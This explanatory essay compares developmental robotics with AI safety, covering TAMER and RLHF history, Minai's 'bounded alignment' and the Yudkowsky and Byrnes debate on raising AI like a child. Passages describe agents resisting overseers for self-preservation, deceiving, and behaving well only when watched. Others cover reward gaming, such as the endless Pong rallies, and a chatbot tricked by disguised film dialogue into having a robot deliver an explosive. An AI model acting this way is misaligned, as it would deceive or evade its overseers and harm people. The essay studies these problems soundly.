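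Children's efficiency as learners ought to interest safety researchers more than it has. Some rules are based on the assumption that dangerous models take a lot of computation to train. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations. If somebody discovered how to make machines learn as efficiently as children, a very capable system might fall well below that threshold. Developmental roboticists, by contrast, expected competence to come slowly, through a body, so they had little reason to prepare for a machine that got an adult's knowledge from text in a few months.

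### Bootstrapping and its limits

In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Mark Stefik and Robert Price (2023) of the Palo Alto Research Center make one of the fullest recent cases for the developmental route. They propose starting a machine with a set of innate abilities, letting it build more through its own exploration, and then having it learn from other people. They illustrate the goal with a toddler who sees his father at a closet with his arms full of parcels. The boy gets up and opens the door. To do the same, a robot would have to work out what the father wants, see that his plan is about to fail, and realise that it could help.

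Stefik and Price acknowledged that developmental robotics had not produced a machine with robust adult-level abilities. Most projects stopped before what they called the Toddler Barrier, at about two years of age, when speech becomes fluent. A system from 2002 learned the nouns for seven kinds of toy from recordings of mothers talking to their babies, and a large European project using the iCub had reached simple grammar by 2014. The next barrier, which they called the Reading Barrier, comes at about six, when children begin to learn from books. They thought a machine had to pass both barriers to draw on what other people know.

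Their description of language models is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 they compared the models to pedantic children with book knowledge and no experience. They wrote that the models were hard to instruct and lacked common sense, and they expected them to stay limited to narrow applications.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it while working with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

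Claude has never handled an object or crossed a room. Its part in the proof refutes the claim that software can't be intelligent without a body, unless "intelligent" is defined to exclude mathematics of the highest order. It also limits what anyone can conclude from the research on grid cells. Four months earlier, Pezzulo and colleagues had described theories that advanced mathematical reasoning builds on experience of moving and acting. That may well be true of people, but it isn't true of every system that can do mathematics.

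A defender of embodiment could say that Claude got its grounding secondhand, since people with bodies wrote the text it learned from and a person also worked on the proof. This seems right, and the defender can still hold that meaning has to start outside language, but has to give up the practical conclusion that each machine must acquire grounding through its own body.

A proof about prime numbers does not refute the other claims, since it does not show whether a machine can carry a tray through a crowd. It also does not show that a model would take up a problem without being given one, so the claim that motivation depends on having needs remains untested. The point about data efficiency still holds, because models learn from vastly more text than any child hears.

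Robots built on large models show how much of the embodiment argument still holds. Engineers typically take a model trained on text and images from the web and train it further on robot movements, so that it can turn a camera image and an instruction into action. *What General Intelligence Requires* observes that such a robot's ideas of "cup", "left of" and "gently" still come largely from the web. Even so, according to Penn Engineering, these robots can respond to nuanced instructions and adapt to new environments, and they are moving into homes, hospitals and warehouses.

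Their weaknesses are mostly physical and social. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026), on the use of an OpenAI model in a robot, notes that such models are good at breaking a task into steps but often overlook physical constraints and adapt poorly to the results of their actions. Pezzulo and colleagues list continual learning and robust interaction with people among the unsolved problems. Penn Engineering also cites a case in which instructions disguised as film dialogue led a chatbot to have a robot deliver an explosive device. Stefik and Price had argued that jokes, teasing and being deceived teach children not to believe everything they hear. They were wrong about how far text alone would take a machine, but similar learning might have helped the robot's chatbot resist the disguised instructions.

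### Self-chosen goals

When experimenters counted the iCub's unassigned pointing and stacking as development, they were applying their field's usual standard. Sandini and colleagues describe the field's aim as a gradual acquisition of knowledge that leads to autonomous decision-making, with curiosity, exploration and motivation as essential ingredients. By this standard, a robot that only follows instructions has failed to develop, even if it follows them well.

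Safety researchers have a general argument for treating the same behaviour as a hazard. Whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it stays switched on and has more resources. So even a harmless-sounding goal can give it a reason to resist its overseers, if it is capable enough to recognise this. A further difficulty with a robot that invents its own goals is that nobody can examine them in advance.

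Minai accepts that such machines would be dangerous and argues that they can't be made perfectly safe. Because people never specify an objective completely, an agent working in an unpredictable world has to devise many of its own sub-goals. Minai thinks this requires a long list of "performance attributes", including autonomy, creativity, lifelong learning and the motivation to pursue goals of its own. He says even a robot waiter would need all of them. But an agent with these attributes is also able to deceive and disobey, and because it never stops learning, it may not keep behaving as well as it did when it left the factory. He also thinks there is no single set of human values for it to align with.

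Minai concludes that the most anyone can hope for is "bounded alignment", behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. The name is an analogy with bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions that are good enough when they can't find the best ones. He says we don't expect perfect behaviour from other people or trained dogs, and shouldn't expect it from machines.

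A safety researcher would probably agree that perfection is out of reach, since the field already plans for failures. They would be more likely to object to "almost always". Minai expects millions or billions of these agents. If a million agents each made a thousand decisions a day, and only one decision in a million was unacceptable, there would be a thousand unacceptable decisions every day. Most might be trivial, but the definition limits how often an agent misbehaves without limiting how much harm that does.

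The comparison with people has a related weakness. We can live with imperfectly aligned neighbours partly because they are about as powerful as we are, and because police and courts can deal with the worst. Minai expects machines that can out-think their overseers, and he dismisses kill switches as "both counterproductive and futile". He admits that people may be no more able to constrain such agents than chimpanzees are to constrain us. Many safety researchers would take this as a reason not to build them. Minai concludes that we must accept the risk or hope that true general intelligence never arrives, which treats its arrival as outside anyone's control.

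The premise about the waiter is also questionable. A waiter needs sub-goals, such as finding a clean glass, but they serve the customer's order and lapse if the customer cancels it, whereas a goal that the robot has for its own sake doesn't lapse. Minai shows that useful agents need the first kind of goal, but then assumes that the second kind comes with it. He would presumably answer that a waiter also has to care about things no customer ordered, such as the safety of a child who runs past while the waiter is carrying soup. That is a good reason to give a robot standing concerns, but not obviously a reason to give it self-preservation, which Minai places at the root of all its drives and which safety researchers would least want there.

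Developmental roboticists have seldom had to decide how to limit a robot's choice of goals, because their measures of success don't require it. A count of new skills, for example, goes up whether or not anyone wanted the robot to have them. *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence* makes a similar criticism of the field's early work, which focused more on how robots acquire abilities than on why they act. Safety researchers usually treat a self-chosen goal as a warning sign, so they have little to tell an engineer who wants a robot to choose its own goals within limits.

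## Did training AI from human feedback begin in developmental robotics?

RLHF, the method behind today's chatbots, mostly did not begin in developmental robotics, although researchers on the edge of the field had the central idea early. At the 2008 ICDL, Knox and Stone (2008), two computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, presented *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which described a program that people train by approving or disapproving of its moves. The program builds a model of what its trainer approves of, then makes whichever move the model rates highest. RLHF also fits a model to people's judgements and trains a machine on it, but the team that made it work for large neural networks in 2017 took its method mainly from outside developmental robotics.

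### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone wanted people with no technical training to be able to teach a machine. Someone who gives a program advice has to know exactly what it is doing wrong, and someone who demonstrates a task has to be able to do it. Judging the machine's behavior is easier, since a person who can't fly a helicopter can still see that it is about to hit a tree.

Knox and Stone tested the idea on Tetris, a game in which shapes made of four blocks fall into a grid and pile up. Filling a row clears it, and the game ends when the pile goes over the top. A learning program would normally get its reward from the game, such as one point for each line cleared. They removed that reward, so the trainer's opinion was the only standard of good play.

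The program describes the board with 22 numbers, or features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). It represents a move only by the change it makes to these features:

Δf = f(after the move) − f(before the move)

To predict the trainer's reward, it multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted reward = w₁Δf₁ + w₂Δf₂ + … + w₂₂Δf₂₂

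When the trainer gives a reward r, the program subtracts its prediction from r to get the error, and then corrects every weight:

w ← w + α · error · Δf

The step size, α, determines how far one piece of feedback can shift the weights.

Suppose that only two features matter. The weights are −0.1 for holes and −0.2 for the height of the tallest column, and α is 0.1. The program places a piece that creates two holes and makes the tallest column one row higher, so it expects a reward of (−0.1 × 2) + (−0.2 × 1) = −0.4. The trainer dislikes the move more than that and gives it −2. The error is −2 − (−0.4) = −1.6, and the weights change as follows:

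- holes: −0.1 + 0.1 × (−1.6) × 2 = −0.42
- height: −0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.6) × 1 = −0.36

Before this feedback, the program scored making one hole (−0.1) above adding a row to the tallest column (−0.2). Now it scores adding the row higher (−0.36, against −0.42 for the hole).

To choose a move, the program works out how the board would look after each legal placement, predicts the reward for each, and chooses the placement with the highest prediction. All the weights start at zero, so its first choices are random. If the trainer gives no feedback, the program doesn't change its weights, because the trainer may be letting it play. Feedback on one move arrives while the next is under way, so the program can repeat a mistake once before the correction takes effect.

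Most reinforcement learning programs also count the rewards they expect later, multiplying each by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away is worth 8.1 now. TAMER in effect sets γ to 0 and considers only the reward for the current move. Knox and Stone did this because the trainer has already considered the move's later effects. A trainer who disapproves of a hole in Tetris does so because it will block lines later. If the program also added up future disapproval, it would count the same harm more than once.

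Knox and Stone expected trainers to become stricter, too. In shaping, a move that earns praise in the first game may earn none in the third. They concluded that a person's reward function changes over time, so a program learning it has to give more weight to recent feedback.

### Fast learning and a low ceiling

Nine people each trained the Tetris program from scratch. Five knew AI well and four had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone didn't tell them how the program learned or which features it used. By the third game, the programs were clearing 65.89 lines on average. Programs that learned without a trainer had barely started learning by then, but most of them eventually did far better.

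| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 (random play until game 100) | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 (random play until game 500) | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | 0 (random play until game 100) | 348,895 | 5,000 |

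The genetic algorithm, which breeds new players from the best of the previous ones, eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER. More training would probably not have closed the gap. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the program could get any better. TAMER's peak is only approximate because one program cleared 809 lines in its ninth game, which raised that game's average by about 90 lines.

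Some of the much stronger programs had also used a weighted sum of features, so Knox and Stone suspected that the problem was their update rule, which had a fixed step size. They also suggested that a weighted sum might be good enough for choosing moves but too simple to represent what a person approves of. They recommended the method for cases where practice is expensive, as with a robot that wears out or breaks things while it learns.

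### Earlier machines that learned from praise

Dog trainers often use a clicker, whose sound the dog has learned to associate with food. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a curiosity researcher, helped adapt the technique to a robot dog in 2002, and another group did something similar with a simulated dog. This work is TAMER's clearest link to developmental robotics. Knox and Stone cited both projects, but objected that neither had used an explicit measure of its dog's performance.

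Peter Stone had also worked on an earlier system that learned from praise. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put a software agent into LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where regular visitors chatted. Every few minutes, Cobot chose among nine actions, including bringing up a topic, introducing two users to each other and keeping quiet. Users could reward or punish it with special commands. It also counted a hug as weaker praise and a spanking as weaker criticism.

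Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, or about one for every twenty actions. A handful of users, whom the researchers called its "parents", did much of the training, and Cobot behaved noticeably differently when they were present. It also learned the tastes of users who had clear ones. Yet its average reward, the usual measure of improvement, fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues explained that satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback, while others got bored with things they had once enjoyed.

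In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) at the MIT Media Laboratory studied whether people use rewards the way learning programs assume. They asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Participants used a mouse to send positive or negative messages and could attach a message to an object by clicking on it. All but one succeeded.

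The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many participants used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to use it. Sophie's program could only treat a hint as praise for whatever the robot had just done. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most people were already giving more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the task correctly, and some said they thought it would learn better that way. The researchers had expected people to give less feedback over time, but participants gave more, apparently because they could see that their feedback was working.

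The study was part of a larger programme that had much in common with developmental robotics. MIT Media Lab's *Socially Guided Machine Learning* describes a teacher who scaffolds and guides a learner's exploration, while the learner communicates how much it has understood. When the teacher is away, the learner explores out of its own curiosity.

Cobot and Sophie both treated a person's reward like any other reward. TAMER learned to predict the person's reward, so it could keep applying the trainer's standards after the trainer stopped giving feedback. RLHF also relies on learning to predict human feedback.

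### From ratings to comparisons

In 2013 Knox and Stone joined Cynthia Breazeal, one of the researchers behind Sophie, to try TAMER on a physical robot. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* describes how Knox trained a wheeled robot, Nexi, using a remote control with one button for +1 and another for −1. He taught it five ways of responding to an object that he moved around: going up to it, stopping at a conversational distance, turning away from it, turning from side to side until the object was back in front (a "toy tantrum"), and moving off when the object came up from behind. Knox used the same program for every behaviour and changed only the rewards he gave. The five behaviours took 54.7 minutes of active training in total, half of it for the first.

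Knox was the only trainer, so the study can't show how well a beginner would do. Most failed sessions failed because Knox misjudged what the robot was perceiving or doing, a problem that a Tetris trainer never has. For example, the cameras that tracked the object sometimes lost it, and he kept rewarding Nexi for its response to the object's outdated position. The researchers fixed this with an alarm.

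In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were concerned instead that AI systems will have objectives that conflict with human values, a danger for which they cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They wanted to train large neural networks from human feedback, but such networks needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than people could feasibly watch.

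They asked people to compare short clips. A person watched two of them, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, or that they were equally good, or that it was impossible to say. Meanwhile a neural network learned to assign a reward to each moment of the agent's behaviour. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

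P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability is 50% when the totals are equal and 73% when R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, as the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since anyone can press the wrong button. This lowers the 73% to 71% and limits the predicted probability of any answer to 95%.

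Training ran in a loop. The agent practised, using the network's current estimate of the reward. The system picked pairs of clips from that practice, mainly pairs on which several versions of the reward network disagreed, and asked a person to choose between the clips in each pair. It then adjusted the network to make the person's choices as probable as possible, and the agent continued with the new estimate. Unlike a TAMER agent, this one tried to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, so it could accept a low reward now for a higher one later.

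On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that had the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. People's comparisons covered less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and his colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which it isn't clear how to write a reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 they spent on computing.

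A few months later, Peter Stone and researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory gave TAMER a deep neural network as well. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play Atari Bowling from the images on the screen. A person watched it play and gave live feedback, which the program applied to whatever the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent scored better than people did, and often better than its own trainer. Other deep learning programs had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270 after days of training.

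Warnell and colleagues contrasted their method with the comparison method used by Christiano's team. Warnell's method needed a few thousand steps of practice instead of about 10 million, ran on a laptop, and didn't need a simulator during the training session, which would be an advantage with a real robot. But before the session, part of the network had already learned to summarise screen images from random play in a simulator. They tested the method on only one game, so it may not learn as quickly on others.

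### Who learned from whom

TAMER and the 2017 method both learn a model of human judgement and use it in place of the person, and TAMER did so nine years earlier. But the first version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues mostly credits other researchers. It credits the basic approach to Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had trained agents from people's preferences between whole attempts at a task, and the method of asking people about short clips to Aaron Wilson and colleagues. It mentions three of Knox's later publications, two of them written with Stone, among studies whose "algorithmic approach is less similar". It does not cite the ICDL paper or any work on Cobot or Sophie.

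The conference version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes the relationship more clearly, acknowledging that TAMER also learns a reward function from human feedback. It lists the differences: TAMER uses ratings instead of comparisons, its trainer watches the agent live, and an agent could learn its tasks much more quickly.

The 2017 team knew about TAMER but did not present its method as a descendant of it. Citations are an imperfect guide to influence, since people pick up ideas in conversation and forget where they came from. But Akrour's work already used a learned reward and Wilson's already used comparisons of clips, which is enough to account for the 2017 method. RLHF would probably look much the same today if Knox and Stone had never presented TAMER in Monterey.

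TAMER's connection to developmental robotics is weak too. None of the 18 references in the ICDL paper is about child development. The Tetris program had no body, no curiosity and no stages of growth, and its ideas came mostly from reinforcement learning and animal training. Some people at ICDL did take an interest, and a paper at the 2012 meeting extended TAMER to tasks with a continuous range of actions. But Peter Stone links most of this research, as a co-author of the papers on Cobot, TAMER, Nexi and Deep TAMER. Live teaching continued as a separate line of work alongside RLHF, and its researchers knew more about how people teach than RLHF researchers did.

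### What the comparisons leave out

Comparing clips avoids several of the problems that arose with Cobot and Sophie. A trainer who has become stricter will still prefer the better of two clips, so rising standards do less damage. The trainer also can't encourage the agent by praising both clips, and has little chance to hint at what it should do next. Christiano's team found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when giving scores.

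The drawback is that the person no longer teaches. The contractors in the 2017 experiments read one or two sentences about the task and then judged hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips. The formula treats their judgments as noisy evidence of a single hidden reward. It doesn't account for how far the learner has progressed or what the person was trying to tell it. Developers of language models have commonly used the same kind of formula, with pairs of written answers instead of clips.

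The contractors still did some teaching, although the method had no way to represent it. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, and so seldom earns a reward. The contractors tended to favour any progress toward overtaking, which amounted to shaping and helped the agent do better than a standard one trained on the game's true score.

The mismatch can also do harm. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways a teacher might use a reward. A dog trainer might give a biscuit to make the dog want to repeat what it did, or to tell the dog that it did the right thing.

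An owner who wants a dog to follow a path to the house, four steps away, might give it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. A dog that understands what the owner means walks straight in and gets four biscuits, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible can keep stepping forward and back. After ten steps it has five biscuits and is still outside. Ho and his co-authors call this a positive reward cycle. A teacher who expected the dog to maximize its biscuits would avoid creating one, perhaps by rewarding the dog only at the door.

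In their first experiment, 39 people responded to virtual dogs that each made a single move on a grid of nine tiles, where a path led round a garden to a house. The responses ranged from a mild electric shock to "a few delicious treats". Participants also said which combinations of reward and punishment they thought a dog would welcome. Judging by these answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one cycle that a reward-seeking dog could exploit. Sixteen of them generally rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house.

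Later experiments let people train a learner over ten simulated days and see the results. Some of the learners were programs that maximised reward. Others treated each response as evidence of what the teacher wanted, according to Bayes' rule:

P(target behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target behaviour) × P(target behaviour)

P(target behaviour) is the probability the learner assigned, before any feedback, to a behaviour being the right one. Ho and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment with 180 people each, and one version replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy. People could teach the learners that treated feedback as a message. They could usually keep the reward-maximisers on the path but often couldn't get them to finish the task. People didn't reduce the rewards that these learners were exploiting, and the better a learner was at maximising reward, the harder it was to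 train.

The grid was designed to make cycles possible, and nobody told the participants that they were teaching an AI system, so the results may not apply directly to people who rate a chatbot. But Sophie's teachers, who knew they were training a robot, had also used rewards to communicate. People who receive rewards and punishments also seem to expect them to communicate something. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveyed a message.

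TAMER ignores future reward, which gives it some protection against cycles. As long as the owner rates a step back lower than a step forward, a short-sighted dog keeps going forward, since it never considers the biscuit it could earn by returning. But Ho and his co-authors point out that short-sighted learners are bad at applying what they have learned to later actions. In their work with Nexi, Knox and colleagues had acknowledged a related drawback, that the trainer has to show the robot what is right in every situation and can't just reward it for reaching a goal.

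The 2017 agents did look ahead, and one of them behaved rather like the pacing dog. When Christiano's team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to rallies that could last forever. The reward network had captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent had maximised that part. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, as parents and dog trainers normally do.

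The dog paced because it had misunderstood what the biscuits meant, so a method that took better account of how people teach might have stopped the pacing. Such a method would help less with a model that had learned exactly what its graders wanted but had still learned to maximize its score instead.

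## Why do safety researchers doubt that an AI can be raised like a child?

Many safety researchers think a kind upbringing produces a kind adult only because children are born with brains that respond in particular ways to affection, example and punishment. An AI lacks these responses unless somebody builds them in or training happens to produce them, so the same treatment may affect it differently or not at all.

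Suppose parents punish a boy for stealing a cookie. He might learn not to steal, or he might learn only not to get caught. The punishment fits both lessons equally well, yet most children develop some real aversion to stealing. In 2022 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky why an AI wouldn't develop a similar aversion. An AI that had learned only not to get caught would behave well as long as people could check on it, much like a model that can identify what its graders want but aims for a high score instead.

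### The detached lever

Yudkowsky had published his answer fourteen years earlier in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The essay's title comes from a science-fiction programme that someone had described to him, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can fly straight through asteroids. Their captain pries off the lever that controls this ability and takes it back to his own ship, which can then fly through asteroids too. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it used to control.

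People who hope to make an AI kind by giving it loving parents are, in Yudkowsky's view, repeating the captain's mistake. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Children respond to their upbringing as they do because of machinery in the brain that they inherit.
2. The machinery is complicated and particular to humans, so other animals respond differently to the same upbringing.
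3. People overlook it because nearly every child has it, whereas upbringing varies from one family to the next.
4. An AI will have similar machinery only if its developers build it in or training happens to produce it.
5. Developers don't know how to build it, and there is no good reason to expect training to produce it.
6. A kind upbringing is therefore not enough to make a kind AI likely.

Anyone who doubts how much a pupil has to bring to a lesson, he suggests, should try raising a fish as a Mormon or sending a lizard to college. Nor do children simply copy their surroundings. Those who grow up hearing an improvised mixture of languages turn it into a creole with a full grammar, which Yudkowsky puts down to brains that are wired for grammar. (Linguists disagree about how much of a creole comes from children.)

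Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the universe, and would keep doing so after even the most loving childhood. This example has limited force because the machine already has its goal when its childhood starts, so its parents can teach it only facts. A language model, by contrast, gets whatever goals it has from its training. Yudkowsky stated his view better when the economist Robin Hanson asked whether a grown AI would at least depend on the environment that raised it. He agreed, but preferred to say that it would depend on how its programmers had made the young AI depend on its environment.

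### Fur coats and stolen cookies

Yudkowsky answered Alexander with an analogy that he had also used in the essay. Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather, but the cold is only part of the cause. Such an animal needs everything required to grow thick fur, plus a way to sense the cold and a connection between the two, so it needs more than an animal that grows thick fur in all weather. An animal of another species might lack this response and get cold without growing a thicker coat.

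By the same reasoning, an AI that becomes kind only if people treat it kindly needs more built-in structure than one that is kind however people treat it. Yudkowsky concluded in 2008 that a programmer who couldn't build an unconditionally kind AI certainly couldn't build a conditionally kind one. He also saw no point in building an AI that misbehaves to test its limits until someone punishes it, when it could just ask what the limits are.

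One reader of the essay pointed out that the rule about complexity fails for general abilities. A program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply any two except 6 and 13. Similarly, a child learns French in France and Japanese in Japan without separate machinery for each language. So the fur coat is a good comparison for a single built-in response, but a poor one for what a general learner picks up. Alexander and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about whether a conscience is more like a built-in response or something a general learner picks up.

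Alexander suggested that children might need very little special machinery to learn not to steal. A five-year-old is bad at judging when he will get caught. He tries stealing only when it seems safe, gets caught anyway, and settles on never stealing. By the time he is clever enough to get away with it, he has stopped experimenting. If this is right, a learner has to acquire the rule before becoming able to evade its teachers.

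Yudkowsky replied that the Soviet Union had tried to raise selfless citizens on the assumption that people have no fixed instincts, and had failed. The failure is weak evidence that human nature limits what upbringing can do, because a dictatorship's education policy isn't a controlled experiment. The failure also doesn't show which instincts are innate.

He also cited the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. People do badly when the rule is that a card with an even number on one side must be red on the other, but much better when it is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. Yudkowsky said the usual explanation is that people have a built-in ability to detect cheats. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thought it more likely that people do well with the drinking rule because it already makes sense to them.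 Another reader tried the puzzle on text-davinci-003, a language model from OpenAI. The model got the standard version wrong ten times out of ten, but it got a version about hands and hot stoves right nine times out of ten. That was an informal test of one model, but the model had no evolved cheat detector, and the stove version didn't involve cheating.

Yudkowsky's better argument is that people's moral feelings came from a limit on evolution that AI training doesn't share. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, which comes to 750 megabytes. He guessed that 90% of it does nothing and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes. Everything innate about human morality had to fit in that space, so evolution relied on simple additions to existing parts. People already predicted what others would do by imagining themselves in the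 same position. A small change made them feel some of what they imagined, so they wince when a rock lands on someone else's foot. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a neural network directly, so Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect their methods to produce the same mechanism.

Alexander asked why engineers couldn't find out how evolution did it and copy the design. Yudkowsky said that nothing like present methods would produce an evolved human with a childhood. This puzzled several readers, since engineers already choose a network's structure, learning rules and rewards by hand, and could in principle write their own equivalent of the 7.5 megabytes. But nobody knows what to write, and Yudkowsky himself said that no one can explain how empathy grows out of genetic wiring. He didn't think the question very important, but Byrnes has spent years on it.

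### Two ingredients

Byrnes is mainly concerned with a future machine that has abilities as broad as a person's (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and learns in much the way a brain does. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains his theory that the brain has two main parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, can do little at birth and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed and supplies the rewards. On this theory, the learning subsystems of squirrels and people are built in much the same way, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because the two species find different things rewarding.

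Some independent evidence supports the division. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had built detailed instructions into those regions. A Harvard laboratory has also identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and prompt the animal to seek company. Neither result confirms the details of Byrnes's theory, many of which remain speculative.

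The hardest part to explain is how a fixed circuit can respond to something the brain has to learn. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires feels ashamed, but evolution can't have wired in the concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A baby laughs when tickled because an innate circuit detects mild danger in a safe setting. An assessor learns which situations come before laughter, and over the years these come to include jokes. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes presents such mechanisms as examples of what neuroscientists should look for, without claiming they are complete or accurate.

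He summarises his proposal for AGI as a sum:

suitable innate social drives + suitable life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals

To show that experience isn't enough, he points to people who have raised a wolf or a chimpanzee in the family from birth. These animals get affection and firm limits, but the stories often end with someone badly injured. A dog brought up in the same home usually turns out well, largely because people have bred dogs for thousands of years. Wolves and chimpanzees are also highly social, so a machine would need the right social drives and not just any.

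Byrnes also thinks parents have less control than they suppose. They can withhold dessert, but they can't change what their child finds rewarding. If a girl enjoys defying them, she can reward herself with defiant thoughts hundreds of times a day, while they can punish her only occasionally, and only for what they notice. Unlike parents, an AI's developers write the reward function, so they can choose what it rewards, but they also have to design the innate drives that evolution gave children.

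### What a childhood can and can't do

Byrnes expects the effects of an AGI's childhood to fade, even if it has the right drives, because it would keep learning after its developers released it. Children adapt to their parents while they live with them, then move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. He thinks an AGI would likewise settle into whatever behaviour best satisfied its innate drives in the real world. He advises developers, as a first approximation, to forget about the childhood.

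His evidence about people comes from behavioural genetics, which he reads as showing that ordinary differences in parenting barely affect what kind of adult a child becomes. That research compares families that mostly treat their children tolerably well, so it can't show what would happen to a learner whose upbringing was unlike any child's. The argument also applies less to present language models. As the *Asterisk* essay notes, no current AI learns fully continuously, and a model's knowledge is fixed once its training ends. Such a model never moves to the distant city, so its training may have a more lasting effect than a human childhood does.

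Byrnes grants that the first approximation is too simple. People from very different cultures and religions disagree about what makes a good life, and severe neglect, as in Romanian orphanages, does lasting damage. Given unlimited time, everyone might drift toward whatever suited their temperament, but an AGI might do something irreversible early on or rewrite its own code in a way that preserved its childhood desires. He therefore thinks an AGI's childhood is worth designing carefully.

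He even thinks raising an AGI in a loving family would probably work if it had the right drives, but he doubts this would be practical. If the machine ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could get twenty years of experience in about a week, but five thousand hours of conversation with people, at human speed, would take another thirty weeks. A developer who skipped the conversations would finish far ahead of one who didn't. Several copies of the machine could save some time by talking to different people at once and then pooling what they learned.

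Byrnes would rather have the AGI learn mostly by watching videos of people, which developers can speed up. Developers could also label the characters it should admire, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire. He thinks Western parents overrate deliberate teaching, which anthropologists have found to be rare in most societies. One of his readers objected that babies learn much better by interacting with people than by watching them. If the same is true of an AGI, slow, real-time interaction might be the only method that works.

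### Sympathy and pride

In 2026 Byrnes published notes on which human drives to copy into an AI. He imagines that someone has worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and asks him what reward function to give the machine. He starts from two drives, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes us feel good when other people feel good and bad when they suffer. Approval Reward makes us feel good when other people think well of us, or when we can imagine that they do. He considers it the source of pride and of much of our respect for social norms.

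Neither the sympathy drive nor the approval drive is safe by itself. A powerful machine with only sympathy might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that the approval drive would prevent this, because a machine that took pride in respecting people's wishes wouldn't drug them against their will. He can't say how strong each drive should be. It also isn't obvious how the machine would learn whose feelings count. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

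Byrnes also returns to the problem of the stolen cookie through an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out. That picture would not restrain a superintelligent machine that could think of lies nobody would ever discover. The optimist replies that people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, and that Byrnes will openly disagree with someone who is sure to think less of him for it, so at least some of his honesty comes from pride in being honest. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

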